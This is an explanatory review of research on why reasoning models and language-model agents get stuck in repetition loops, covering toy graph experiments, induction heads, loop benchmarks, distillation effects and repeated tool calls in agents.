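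The trained network was a Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, with 12 layers and 85 million parameters. On the graph with five long branches, it looped heavily under greedy decoding and reached the goal less than 20% of the time, which is worse than guessing a branch at random. With five short branches, where the choice at the root is learnable, it was nearly perfect and didn't loop. The jump back to the start was equally common in both sets of training walks. This comparison is the best evidence for the mechanism because it shows that an easily learned cyclic action does little harm unless it competes with an action that is hard to learn.

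On the long branches, the network's probability of jumping back tended to fall over repeated visits to the root, which would let some walks escape. The simple calculation doesn't capture this decline. In a variant where the training walks sometimes took a wrong branch, the probability stayed near 0.3, as the proposition predicts.

Shrinking the network brought the loops back even on the short branches. In a version with more possible node labels, the 12-layer network never looped under greedy decoding, but a 2-layer network jumped from the root to the start about 10 times per walk, and a 1-layer network about 53 times. The small networks also overestimated the probability of the jump. Its true probability was 0.3, but averaged over walks, the 2-layer network gave it 0.36 and the 1-layer network 0.53. The proposition doesn't predict this excess. The researchers suspect that it comes from neural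 networks' bias toward simple functions, but they leave that question to future work.

Applying the result to language is more complicated because a step in a proof is a chunk of many tokens, while each action in the graph is a single token. The researchers show that training treats the probability of a whole chunk the same way as that of a single token, but greedy decoding compares individual tokens. If all five possible next steps began with the word "Consider", that word would have a total probability of 0.7 and be chosen over the first word of the restatement. The student would then commit to one of the five steps, possibly a wrong one, but it wouldn't loop at that point. The mechanism is strongest when the hard steps begin with different words and the easy one has a standard opening.

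#### A trace with pairs of letters

In one 2025 AIME problem, the letters A to L are randomly divided into six pairs, each pair is written as a two-letter word with its letters in alphabetical order, and the words are listed alphabetically. The task is to find the probability that the last word contains G. OpenThinker3-1.5B correctly counted the possible pairings, then repeatedly explained that each word consists of two letters in alphabetical order. It briefly moved on, restated the question several times, and then went back to repeating the point about alphabetical order until its budget ran out.

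The useful next step is to notice that no pair can have both letters from H to L, because that word would come alphabetically after any word containing G. Both models continued from the point where the last loop began, five times each with greedy decoding. All five student continuations looped. None of the teacher's did, although some missed a case and got the count wrong. When the models continued from the same point with sampling at temperature 0.7, GPT-5 judged that 34 of the teacher's 50 continuations contained a useful insight, compared with 1 of the student's 50.

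Pipis and colleagues call this behavior risk aversion, which is a little misleading because the student doesn't weigh any risk. It gives a useful step too little probability, so greedy decoding, which always selects the most probable step, skips it.

### The same mistake on every return

The second mechanism can cause repetition even when no step is hard to learn. In another version of the star graph, the training walk chooses each of the five branches with probability 0.2 whenever it is at the root. It follows the branch to its leaf and returns to the root to try again if the leaf isn't the goal. The choice of branch isn't hard to learn, because even a perfect learner would have to guess.

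The trained network came close to the right probabilities, with errors of perhaps 0.05 on probabilities around 0.2. Under greedy decoding, these errors were enough that only 44.43% of walks reached the goal, and the most visited branch in each walk was visited 11.84 times on average.

Small errors cause loops only if they persist from one visit to the next. If the errors were independent, a different branch would rank first each time, and the greedy walk would search the graph as if at random. After 12 visits, it would have missed the goal in only about 7% of cases (0.8^12). If the same branch always ranked first, the walk would succeed only when that branch led to the goal, which is 20% of the time. The measured accuracy lies between these two cases, so the errors must persist to a considerable degree.

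The researchers compared consecutive visits to the root within a walk. The branch with the highest probability was the same on both visits in 80.46% of cases. Self-reinforcement could explain why the top branch persists, since the network's earlier choice is now part of its context. It can't so easily explain why the second-ranked branch was the same in 60.29% of cases, compared with about 20 to 25% for a random ranking, because the greedy walk doesn't take that branch and there is no earlier choice to copy. Some of the preference must therefore come from how the network processes that particular graph, regardless of its earlier choices.

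The test is not fully conclusive because the top branch changes on about one visit in five, so a branch that ranks second now may have ranked first earlier in the walk and left a trace in the context. The 60.29% figure rules out self-reinforcement as the whole cause but doesn't show how much it contributes. When the researchers changed the training walks to favor unvisited branches, the greedy loops disappeared.

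#### Both mechanisms together

The two mechanisms can also combine. Suppose a graph has ten branches, and the training walk takes the correct one with probability 0.5 and each of four wrong ones with probability 0.125. The network can't yet tell the branches apart, and the walk has just come back from a wrong one. The network can recognize that branch from the record of the walk, so it correctly assigns it a probability of 0.125. It still can't distinguish the other nine, so it splits the remaining 0.875 evenly among them, giving each about 0.097. The most probable choice is therefore the branch that the walk has already shown to be wrong.

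The trained network's behavior was consistent with this calculation. Only 15.0% of greedy walks succeeded, and the network ranked the same branch first on 94.58% of consecutive visits. Pipis and colleagues offer the calculation as a possible explanation. If it is correct, a failed attempt can make its own repetition more likely even though the training data strongly favor the correct branch.

#### A trace with eight digits

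Another problem from the same contest asks how many numbers that use each of the digits 1 to 8 once are divisible by 22. OpenThinker3-1.5B correctly worked out that the four digits in odd positions must add up to 18, as must the four in even positions. It then set aside the last digit, which has to be even, but still required the other three digits in even positions to add up to 18. That would make the last digit 0, which isn't available. The model noticed the contradiction, started again, and made the same mistake five more times.

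The model left this loop only by making a new mistake. Later it listed sets of three digits that add up to 17, found all three that exist, and then kept rechecking the same few sets until the budget ran out.

All five of the teacher's greedy continuations from the first contradiction corrected the error and reached the right answer. The student repeated the mistake two or three more times, recovered, and then got stuck in another loop. The teacher nearly always takes the right step after the first contradiction, so the trace resembles the ten-branch graph more than the one with five equal branches, as the researchers point out. All five of the teacher's continuations from the start of the second loop also got stuck. By then, the teacher was continuing repetitive text that it hadn't written.

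### The correction and the distance to real models

The first version of the toy experiments had an error, which Taehyun Kim pointed out. Training in batches requires sequences of equal length, so the code fills out shorter walks with padding tokens, which the network should ignore. The code did not specify which token was padding, so the padding remained visible to the network during training. The researchers retrained the affected networks and replaced the figures.

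Correcting the error changed some observations. The 12-layer network now assigns roughly the true probability to the jump back to the start, and the clear overestimates occur in smaller networks and early in training. How confidence grows during a loop also changed in the task with equal branches. The main conclusions stayed the same, and the error did not affect the measurements on real reasoning models.

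A larger problem is applying results from the graph to a chain of thought. The graph's actions and their probabilities are known. In real text, two sentences can express the same step in different words, and nobody has a reliable way to group all possible continuations into steps and measure the probability of each. Several causes also act at once in a real model, whereas the toy task was designed to separate them. The evidence linking the mechanisms to real models is mostly two traces from one small model. The traces fit the account reasonably well, but nobody knows what share of real loops either mechanism explains.

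### Rival accounts and later evidence

In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) dispute part of this explanation. They built a benchmark of 700 tasks that tend to cause loops, such as long division to hundreds of digits and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. They found no significant correlation between looping and either model size or distillation, and concluded that loops come from how models generate text rather than from limited capacity.

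Duan and colleagues' own numbers are more favorable to Pipis and colleagues than this conclusion suggests. Duan and colleagues count two types of loop, one in which a model repeats digits and one in which it repeats statements.

| Model | Digit loops | Statement loops |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17.1% | 44.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 19.1% | 37.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 14.0% | 36.0% |
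| Qwen3-8B | 18.9% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.0% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.4% | 4.3% |

Statement loops, the kind in the two AIME traces, become rarer with size in both families. Digit loops don't, and they are about as common in models without reasoning training, where statement loops are rare. Digit loops therefore probably have a separate cause. Duan and colleagues suggest that a square root can produce a long run of zeros, which fills the recent context and makes more zeros likely. The finding on distillation is harder to dismiss. A distilled 8B model looped less than the ordinary Qwen3-8B, at 15.4% against 29.3% for both types together, so a distilled model can evidently learn well enough to avoid most loops.

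*When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) provides independent evidence that larger models loop less. It examines failed solutions to AIME 2025 problems and counts how often a model resumes from a point it has already found to be wrong. This measure includes repeated ideas as well as repeated text. Loops were common with both greedy decoding and sampling.

#### What sets off a loop

For statement loops, Duan and colleagues propose that the model reaches an impasse, where it can neither solve the problem nor stop, and tries again with words like "But" and "Wait". In a comparison of 50 looping and 50 normal responses, such words were unusually frequent just before the repetition began, and the network's attention to them was unusually high. This may only show that stuck models often write these words. An impasse is also roughly what we would expect if the model makes an easy restart instead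 of taking a hard step, so the two accounts are largely compatible.

Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization*, from July 2026, gives these words a similar role. The company, which develops small language models, argues that training makes some tokens too probable in general, and that a model falls back on them when it is uncertain. But in the paper's list of tokens that began a loop, "the" comes first with 11.4%. "Alternatively", "Wait" and "But" together account for about 8%, so most loops start with other tokens.

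Liquid AI then found the token at which each loop began and trained the model to prefer other plausible tokens there, changing as little else as possible. Loops fell from 10.2% to 1.4% of responses in an early version of its LFM2.5-2.6B model, and from 22.9% to 1% in Qwen3.5-4B under greedy decoding. Test scores also rose, although the training taught the models no new mathematics. In the star graph, this is like leaving the choice at the root as hard as before but lowering the probability of jumping back to the start below 0.14, so that the greedy walk has to take a branch. The results support the idea that loops begin at particular points where the model gives too much probability to the wrong token. They also suggest that a model can avoid most loops without first learning the hard steps.

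The problem also occurs in large models. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centered models, describes the same kind of training stage for models with 0.9 to 375 billion parameters.

Reinforcement learning may reduce looping more than the results of Pipis and colleagues suggest. Phi-4-reasoning-plus is Phi-4-reasoning with a little reinforcement learning added, and the two loop about equally often. In Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking*, the loop rate was 15.74% after the middle stage of training and still 14.98% after the model had learned to imitate example answers. It fell to 4.32% after training on preferences between answers, and to 0.36% after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. These last two stages, which removed nearly all the loops, score responses the model might actually produce.

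#### Teachers that join in

Training a model on scores of its own responses can also make repetition much worse. In on-policy distillation, the student writes a response and the teacher scores each token by the probability it assigns to it. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mismatch Matters*, report that the share of responses with repetitive loops rose from 16.8% to 48.4% during such training. When they gave the teacher the start of a student's loop and let it continue greedily, it continued the loop in 93% of cases, so its scores reward repetition. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) finds the same, and adds that the teacher rarely writes repetitive responses itself.

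So a teacher may have a low loop rate because it rarely enters loops, not because it can get out of them. This fits the second loop in the problem with eight digits, where QwQ-32B got stuck as soon as it was given the student's repetition. Inside a loop, the student in Yu and colleagues' experiments matched its teacher almost perfectly, token by token, so the "errors in learning" that matter must come before the repetition starts.

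The teacher model is much more robust earlier in a response. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) looks at student models that reached a correct intermediate answer, began to recheck it needlessly, and ended with a wrong one. Given the same opening text, their teachers kept the correct answer 89 to 95% of the time.

#### Loops without a hard step

Some loops don't fit any of these accounts well. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026) compares ordinary prose with structured output, such as data in a fixed format. Under default settings, Qwen3-4B looped on none of its prose prompts but on 21% of the structured ones, while Llama-3.1-8B looped on 7% of the prose prompts and 16% of the structured ones. Filling in a table or a list of records rarely requires a difficult inference, but the format repeats, so each new line looks much like the last. The paper therefore treats how a loop starts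 and why the model can't get out as separate questions, and concentrates on the second.

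## Why repetition gets harder to leave as it continues

In the eight-digit problem, the teacher, QwQ-32B, could resolve the student's first contradiction but couldn't leave the student's second loop under greedy decoding. Pipis and colleagues found that with sampling at temperature 0.7, the teacher got past the contradiction in all 50 continuations but made progress from inside the loop in only 34 of 50. For the student, the figures were 19 and 10. The contradiction and the loop call for different steps, so repetition may not explain the whole drop. But self-reinforcement would produce such a drop, since each repetition makes the next one more probable.

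In the six rooms, an agent with an escape probability of 0.1 needed ten passes on average to leave its loop, and it always left eventually. Suppose instead that the escape probability starts at 0.1 and halves on every pass. The chance of never leaving is then

(1 − 0.1) × (1 − 0.05) × (1 − 0.025) × … ≈ 0.81,

so about four in five agents stay forever, although the first pass is no harder to leave than before.

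If a language model's loop is L tokens long and the model continues it at each token with probability q, the probability of escaping during one pass is 1 − q^L. For a loop of 30 tokens, that is 79% at q = 0.95, 26% at q = 0.99 and 3% at q = 0.999. Greedy decoding stays in a loop as long as the same tokens remain the most probable, even without self-reinforcement. Self-reinforcement widens their lead, so small changes in the context no longer change the output. It also raises q, which removes most of the chances to escape that sampling would offer.

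### Early measurements

In 2020, Holtzman and colleagues showed that language models of the time wrote generic and repetitive text at low temperatures. Their work drew wide attention to the problem, which they called "neural text degeneration". In 2022, Xu and colleagues found that the probability of repeating the preceding text rises with each repetition. The problem became less severe as models grew and their training data improved, then returned with reasoning models.

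Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, measured next-token probability during repetition in Pythia-1.4B, a small research model. They gave it the first 50 characters of 16,000 human-written sentences and let it continue each one greedily. It fell into repetition in 82% of cases. They then built a second set of prompts, each containing only one of the repeated phrases, written twice. Both sets led to the same repeated text, and in both the average probability of the next token rose over the first ten cycles.

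The probability was high from the first cycle after ordinary text, but in the second set it began much lower and rose steeply once the context held two copies. Selection partly explains the first result, because the researchers kept only prompts after which the model repeated itself. The second result is better evidence of self-reinforcement, because little else in the context made the phrase probable.

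### How a network copies

A Transformer contains attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current position. Some of them, called induction heads, continue patterns. If the text contains "the pair sorted" and the latest word is "pair", an induction head raises the probability of "sorted". It relies on a head in an earlier layer that marks each position with the token just before it, so the position of "sorted" carries the mark "pair". The induction head then gives most weight to positions whose mark matches the current token and raises the probability of the tokens at those positions.

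Each repetition adds another match. Suppose a head gives a matching position 100 times the weight of any other position. In a context of 1,000 tokens, one match gets 9% of the head's attention, ten matches get 50%, and thirty get 76%. Real heads don't weight positions this uniformly, but in a loop the same token follows every match, so copying could easily reinforce itself.

Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, tested this by disabling attention heads, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 of them. They took 100 repetitive texts that the model had generated with greedy decoding and disabled heads at the point where the repetition began. Disabling the 3% of heads that matched patterns most strongly sharply reduced the repetition. But disabling randomly chosen heads also reduced it somewhat, and disabling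 a larger share of the pattern-matching induction heads brought it back.

Induction heads contribute to repetition, but the experiment doesn't show that they sustain it alone. Mahaut and Franzon offer a possible reason why random heads matter too. In their natural loops, nearly all heads pushed slightly toward continuing the cycle, while two heads active in both conditions peaked when the context held two copies. But they only compared the heads' activity and didn't switch any off.

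Removing induction heads is also a poor remedy, because models need them to learn from examples in the prompt. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova found that disabling a few of them brought performance on abstract patterns close to chance. Doan and colleagues gave Llama ten examples and had it label strings such as "XHXH" as patterned or not. Disabling 3% of its heads reduced the share of patterned strings it recognized by about 75 percentage points.

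A finer intervention targets individual neurons. *Repetition Neurons* (2024) identifies neurons that are more active during repetition than before it, and raises their activity while the model writes ordinary text. The model typically finished its sentence and then began copying text from before the intervention. Raising the activity of random neurons also caused repetition, but less often. Doan and colleagues disabled 250 repetition neurons in the middle layers, which reduced repetition and lowered performance on the pattern tasks by at most seven percentage points.

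*Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (2025) reports similar effects in both directions for "features", patterns of activity spread over many neurons. Strengthening these features had a larger effect in GPT-2 small than in Gemma-2-2B or Llama-3.1-8B. All of these experiments used ordinary language models, so it's unclear how well the results carry over to long chains of thought.

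### One looping example in a thousand

Copying circuits may be how repetition reinforces itself, but they don't explain why training would leave a model so ready to continue a loop. Pipis and colleagues showed that very little looping text in the training data is enough to make it do so. They returned to the star graph in which the greedy network keeps jumping from the root to the start, and this time gave each training walk a 0.1% chance of only alternating between the start and the root.

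They recorded the probability of the jump at every visit to the root in 4,000 greedy walks. With the looping examples, this probability rose toward 1 in most walks as the visits accumulated, whereas it stayed level or fell without them.

A perfect learner would do much the same, as a short calculation with Bayes' rule shows. An ordinary walk goes from the start to the root with probability 0.7 and jumps back with probability 0.3, so it completes one such pass with probability 0.21. A looping walk always does. Each pass therefore multiplies the odds that this is a looping walk by 1/0.21, or about 4.8. The odds begin at roughly 1 to 1,000, and the correct probability of another jump develops like this:

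| Visit to the root | Probability of jumping back |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 0.84 |
| 8 | 0.99 |

After eight visits separated only by jumps, another jump is the best prediction, so the network's growing certainty is justified in this setting. Its mistake comes at the first visit, when it jumps back instead of taking the correct branch.

At temperature 0.2, in the version without wrong branches, the looping examples also raised the network's average number of jumps per walk from about 6 to 34 and lowered its accuracy from 20% to 10%.

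The effect was weaker in the graph with five equally good branches. The average probability of the most visited branch rose clearly only when looping examples made up 1% of the training data, going from 0.21 at the first visit to 0.80 at the tenth. Even then, walks looped only slightly more under sampling, because they seldom returned to one branch often enough for its probability to build up. Where the training walks favored unvisited branches, there was no greedy loop to strengthen, and adding looping examples made no difference. Pipis and colleagues therefore call self-reinforcement a catalyst, since it strengthens a loop that something else has started.

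The evidence from real models is observational. In the two AIME traces from OpenThinker3-1.5B, the probability of the top token rose toward 1 after the final loop began. The researchers suggest that some pretraining documents repeat the same text many times, and that these have the same effect as the looping walks in the toy task. Testing this would require removing those documents and retraining the model, which the researchers did only with the walks in the toy task.

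### Inside the loops of reasoning models

Duan and colleagues studied loops in real reasoning models in more detail. Their benchmark, LoopBench, contains 100 problems of each of seven kinds. Three kinds require long calculations (square roots, long division and Newton's method), and the other four are Tower of Hanoi puzzles, truth-teller puzzles, path planning and logical paradoxes. They count a response as a digit loop, which they call a numerical loop, if a repeated sequence of digits runs to more than 500 tokens.

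| Model | Released | Digit loops | Statement loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | July 2024 | 17.9% | 2.9% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | January 2025 | 16.9% | 24.6% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | April 2025 | 27.8% | 13.4% |
| gpt-oss-20B | August 2025 | 13.7% | 8.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, thinking | August 2025 | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| MiMo-V2-Flash, thinking | December 2025 | 18.6% | 4.9% |

The researchers ran the open models at temperature 0.6, except MiMo-V2-Flash, which they accessed through its developer's service with default settings, as they did Claude. None of these models is recent by late-2026 standards.

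Some of the published problems are flawed in ways that affect these rates. The 500-token threshold assumes that no problem asks for more than 500 digits, but one asks for the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The root is exactly 9,999, so the correct answer ends in 700 zeros, and a model that uses one token per digit would be marked as looping for writing it.

Another problem asks for a path through a four-dimensional grid from (0, 0, 0, 0) to (9, 9, 9, 9). Each step changes one coordinate by 1, and the path must avoid points whose coordinates add up to a multiple of 3. Every path has to pass through a point whose coordinates add up to 3, so the problem has no solution. A Tower of Hanoi puzzle among the published examples of loops is also impossible. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B wrote that the puzzle was perhaps impossible, but then went back to the instructions. At least some of these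 loops therefore show that a model can't stop when there is no answer, rather than that it can't find one.

#### Certainty, meaning and attention

When repetition began, the entropy of the next-token distribution, which measures how widely the probability is spread, fell almost to zero. Two equally likely tokens give 1 bit of entropy, while a 99% to 1% split gives 0.08 bits. The network's internal activity also became nearly identical from one cycle to the next, and a simple classifier could use this activity to distinguish looping text from normal text with about 99% accuracy.

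These measurements describe the loop well but don't show what causes it. When the recent text is the same as it was one cycle earlier, the model's internal activity should be similar too. How sudden the change appears may also depend on where the loop is considered to begin. Duan and colleagues mark the point where the wording starts to repeat, but by then the model has often been repeating the same ideas for a while.

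They found this by sorting the sentences in each response into 200 groups according to the network's internal activity. In the cases they plotted, the sequence of groups became periodic before any sentence recurred word for word. The same happened in the problem with pairs of letters, where the student kept explaining alphabetical order in new words before it settled on fixed sentences. Duan and colleagues also base their proposed early-warning method on this pattern. However, a periodic sequence of groups is weaker evidence of repeated ideas than it looks, because a group can contain sentences with a similar function, such as "Wait, let me think differently", even when the model then tries something new.

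Duan and colleagues also argue that words like "Wait" and "But", which cluster just before a loop, help cause it by disrupting the network's attention. They didn't remove the words to see whether the loops disappeared, so their evidence is only correlational.

One proposed explanation for why loops persist is a V-shaped attention pattern, in which the network attends mostly to the first few tokens and the most recent ones. This pattern is normal and does no harm in ordinary text. In a loop, however, the recent tokens are repetitions, so the network predicts the next token mainly from repeated text, which makes another repetition more likely. This explanation is plausible for short loops. It works less well when a cycle is longer than the stretch of recent text that gets most of the attention, because that stretch then contains no earlier copy. To continue such a loop, the network has to copy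 from further back, as induction heads do.

#### Changing the text

Once a loop had started, Duan and colleagues inserted a sentence telling the model to conclude and give its answer. Given 4,000 more tokens, the models finished their chain of thought in 58 to 82% of statement loops, depending on the model. Inserting the sentence at the first warning signs instead raised the rate by 2 to 8 percentage points in all eight models tested.

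So loops depend on the text in the context, and they're slightly easier to break early. But the experiment doesn't test the V-shaped pattern, because an instruction to stop could work through any mechanism. The experiment also counts finished chains of thought, not correct answers.

### Does model size matter?

Duan and colleagues disagree with Pipis and colleagues about whether larger models loop less. Duan and colleagues' results at temperature 0.1, their closest setting to greedy decoding, explain much of this disagreement. The columns give each model's size in parameters.

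| Family and type of loop | 7–8 billion | 14 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen, digits | 30.6% | 30.4% | 21.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen, statements | 61.4% | 45.1% | 45.4% |
| Qwen3, digits | 25.3% | 29.6% | 33.4% |
| Qwen3, statements | 10.3% | 7.1% | 7.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct, digits | 51.4% | 49.7% | 50.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct, statements | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.1% |

In the R1-Distill family, which both groups tested, the total falls from 92% to 67% as model size increases. In Qwen3, the larger models have somewhat fewer statement loops but more digit loops, which cancels the trend. AIME problems don't require hundreds of digits, so Pipis and colleagues would have seen few digit loops. Part of the rise in Qwen3 might come from larger models correctly carrying out long calculations, if other problems resemble the one with 700 zeros.

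The choice of models also matters. At 32 billion parameters, the total ranges from about 40% for Qwen3 to 67% for R1-Distill-Qwen, so differences in training can outweigh differences in size, and pooling the families then hides a trend within one of them. To study distillation, Pipis and colleagues compared students with their teachers, while Duan and colleagues compared distilled models with other models. A student can loop more than its teacher but less than another model of its size.

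Decoding settings probably contribute too. Duan and colleagues used a repetition penalty of 1.1 in all their tests, which lowers the score of tokens that have already appeared. Pipis and colleagues used no penalty. Duan and colleagues found that R1-Distill-Qwen-7B looped in 17% of responses on AIME 2025 at temperature 0.1. Pipis and colleagues measured 49% for the same model under greedy decoding, on the 2024 and 2025 problems combined. The penalty, the slight randomness and the different definitions of a loop could all have lowered the 17% figure. That figure also comes from only 30 responses, so one loop changes it by more than three percentage points.

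Overall, larger reasoning models seem to enter statement loops less often than smaller ones with otherwise similar training. There is less evidence that size helps them escape. When Duan and colleagues inserted their instruction to conclude into ongoing statement loops, R1-Distill-Qwen finished its chain of thought in 80% of cases with 7 billion parameters, 68% with 14 billion and 82% with 32 billion.

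## How language-model agents come to repeat actions

Language-model agents often repeat a command that has just failed, partly because of the way their software records the failure. Unlike a model that reasons alone and sees only its own text, an agent also gets responses from the world, such as error messages and test results. These responses should make loops rarer, because they give the agent a reason to try something else when a command fails.

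### One failing call over four rounds

An agent consists of a model and a surrounding program, the harness. In each round, the harness gives the model the task, a description of the available tools and a transcript of everything that has happened so far. The model writes a tool call, and the harness runs it and adds the call and its result to the transcript. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, writes this as

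C(t+1) = C(t) ⊕ (a(t), o(t)),

where C is the context, a is the action, o is the observation that comes back, and ⊕ means "append".

Suppose an agent has to add a meeting to a calendar. The tool accepts dates only in the form 2026-03-03, but the model writes "3 March", and the tool returns "invalid argument". Everything that led the model to write "3 March" is still in the context, along with a copy of the failed call. The error is evidence against that call but doesn't show which format would work. If the model repeats the call, the transcript gains another copy, followed by the same error. After three such failures, the transcript resembles a text in which this call always follows this error, which is the kind of pattern that induction heads continue.

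Gumaan measured how recording a failed call in the transcript changes the probability of repeating it, using six small models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters in a simulated office with twelve tools. Each failing call was a correct call with one small error added, so every model faced the same mistakes. Among four candidates (the failing call, the correct call and two other wrong calls), the failing call had an average probability of 0.06 before the attempt and 0.54 after the transcript recorded the failure. In the two models tested with further failures, the exact call was about 28 times as likely after two identical failures as after one, and about 56 times as likely after three as after one.

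Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgment to test whether the message or the copied call caused the increase in repetition. Most of the increase remained, and Gumaan attributes 83% of the effect to the presence of the call itself. Shortening the error to a bare category, or adding a hint about the correct argument, did not measurably change the chance of repetition. A vague error probably does harm instead by omitting information the model needs to write the correct call.

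The models behind these averages differed widely. With greedy decoding, the three SmolLM2 models would have repeated the failed call word for word in 27 to 43% of cases, Qwen2.5-0.5B in 3%, and Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B in none. The effect was weaker in the larger models of each family. A line fitted through all six models reaches zero at about 38 billion parameters, but leaving out one model at a time moves that point to between 20 and 79 billion. Gumaan rejects the estimate as a forecast.

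#### Deleting the failed attempt

In an experiment by Gumaan, deleting failed calls from the transcript, which leaves the agent no failed call to copy, made it repeat them more often. Gumaan ran Qwen2.5-0.5B on 24 tasks, with greedy decoding and at most six steps per task. With the ordinary transcript, 31% of the agent's failed actions were exact repeats of an earlier failure. When the harness deleted each failed attempt, 80% were.

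Deleting an attempt from the transcript restores the context that produced it, so a deterministic model makes the same call again, like the agent in the six rooms. Gumaan notes that randomness would help, because the model could make a different choice in the same context. An ordinary transcript keeps each attempt, so the context is different every time, and the repetition comes from the model copying its earlier calls.

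Replacing the failed call with a short description of what went wrong avoids both problems. It lowered the share of repeats from 31% to 16%, although with so few tasks the difference could be chance. The agent didn't solve more tasks, partly because 18% of its actions were prose where the harness required a tool call. Changing what the agent observes may also reduce repetition, as Zenkri and Brock found with a mechanical puzzle called the Lockbox.

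### Exact repeats, alternation and rewording

The calendar agent could get stuck by sending the same call every time, or by alternating between two actions, such as listing the existing events and then trying the same call again. It could also keep rewording the date, trying "3 March", then "March 3", then "3rd of March", while making the same mistake about the format each time.

Researchers count these forms differently. *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026) classes a run in a text-based environment as looping if the agent takes one action at least five times in a row or a single action makes up at least half of all steps. An agent that does a few other things and then alternates between two actions until its budget runs out meets neither condition, because each action makes up just under half of the steps. *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (2026) checks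 separately for identical consecutive actions, repeating sequences, and stretches of similar but not identical behavior. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) also counts steps that repeat the same intent without progress. This includes repeated actions that are worded differently, but it requires judging what the agent intended.

Copying explains exact repeats better than rewording. In Gumaan's experiment, the number of repeats did not rise when calls that differed only in formatting or argument order were counted as identical, so the small model was writing exactly the same call. An agent that keeps rewording a request is more likely holding on to a false belief, such as that the tool accepts dates in everyday formats. *UltraHorizon* (2025) describes a broader version of this problem, in which agents keep assumptions and habits from early in a run and explore only a narrow range of familiar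 actions.

Evidence from larger models also points to earlier mistakes as a cause. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 runs by agents using models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5. They used two language models to classify 6,967 mistakes from the software-engineering and computer-use runs. Faulty actions, including invalid commands and repeated ones, made up 45% of the total. Only 35% of these faulty actions were new errors, compared with 69% of reasoning errors, and the rest followed from an earlier mistake. The two classifying models often disagreed on the finest categories, so the study gives no reliable figure for repeated actions alone.

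In the software tasks, a step was wrong 3% of the time after a correct step and 40% of the time after a wrong one. In the computer-use tasks, the figures were 5% and 58%. Some of this difference must come from hard tasks, where many steps are wrong whether or not one error causes the next.

Feedback seems to matter more here than in Gumaan's small models. After a first mistake, software agents solved the task in 72% of runs and computer-use agents in only 19%, even though computer-use agents usually noticed the mistake in their reasoning and software agents usually didn't. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference in success to failing tests and detailed error reports, which software agents get and computer-use agents often don't. This is plausible, but the tasks also differ in other ways.

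An agent can repeat an action without failing. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) counts a step as repeated if the agent has already taken the same action in the same state at least twice. Its agent, Jev-1.13.0, chose the right tool in all 200 cases of a test that required only one choice, but it often looped in longer tasks.

| Tasks | Repeated steps in failed runs | Runs with any repeated step | Of these, solved |
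|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 48% | 44 of 134 | 14 |
| MapReader | 88% | 64 of 100 | 3 |
| Cooking | 77% | 51 of 100 | 7 |

### Going in circles on Wikipedia

In *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark*, Ziomek, Bankes and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 models on a game in which the player clicks links to get from one Wikipedia page to another. The model sees the titles of the current page and the target, a list of the pages it has visited, and up to 50 links. It can make up to 30 clicks. The shortest route takes 3 or 4 clicks in the 200 easy games, 5 or 6 in the 150 medium ones, and 7 or 8 in the 100 hard ones.

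The researchers counted a game as containing a loop if the model visited any page more than once. The recovery rate is the share of those games that the model still won.

| Difficulty | Model | Games with a loop | Recovery rate | All games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Gemini 3 Pro | 13% | 62% | 95% |
| Medium | Kimi K2 | 73% | 29% | 45% |
| Medium | Llama 3.3 70B | 73% | 17% | 39% |
| Hard | Gemini 3 Pro | 86% | 10% | 23% |
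| Hard | Claude Opus 4.5 | 92% | 12% | 18% |

Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest recovery rates on the hard games. Most models had rates close to zero.

Counting any return to an earlier page as a loop is a weak definition, since going back is often the right move after a wrong turn. Loops defined this way are also hard to avoid in a lost game, which always lasts the full 30 clicks. The table implies that models won nearly every game without a loop. Gemini 3 Pro had no loop in 14% of the hard games and recovered in 10% of the other 86%. Winning all the games in both groups would give the 23% it won. Ziomek and colleagues found that, across models, success was about one percentage point lower for each additional point of looping. This roughly follows from the arithmetic if models win nearly all games without loops and few of the others, so it doesn't show that loops cause the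 losses.

Repeated visits to a single page are better evidence that models were stuck. On the hard games, GPT-5 Nano visited its most frequent page an average of 7.1 times, while Kimi K2 averaged 6.2 visits to its most frequent page.

#### Noticing a loop without leaving it

In one hard game, the target was the Indian village of Rojhuwas. Gemini 3 reached the area by its eighth click, then spent most of its remaining clicks alternating between two pages, Bawal and Rewari. On the Rewari page, it reasoned that Bawal was the most direct route because the village is in the Bawal subdistrict. On the Bawal page, it found no link to the village and reasoned that the page for Rewari, the district headquarters, might list it.

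Each choice is sensible by itself, but together they form a cycle of period 2. The prompt may make this more likely because it lists the pages visited but not the links on them or the model's reasons for leaving. The model therefore has to infer what it has already tried from page titles alone.

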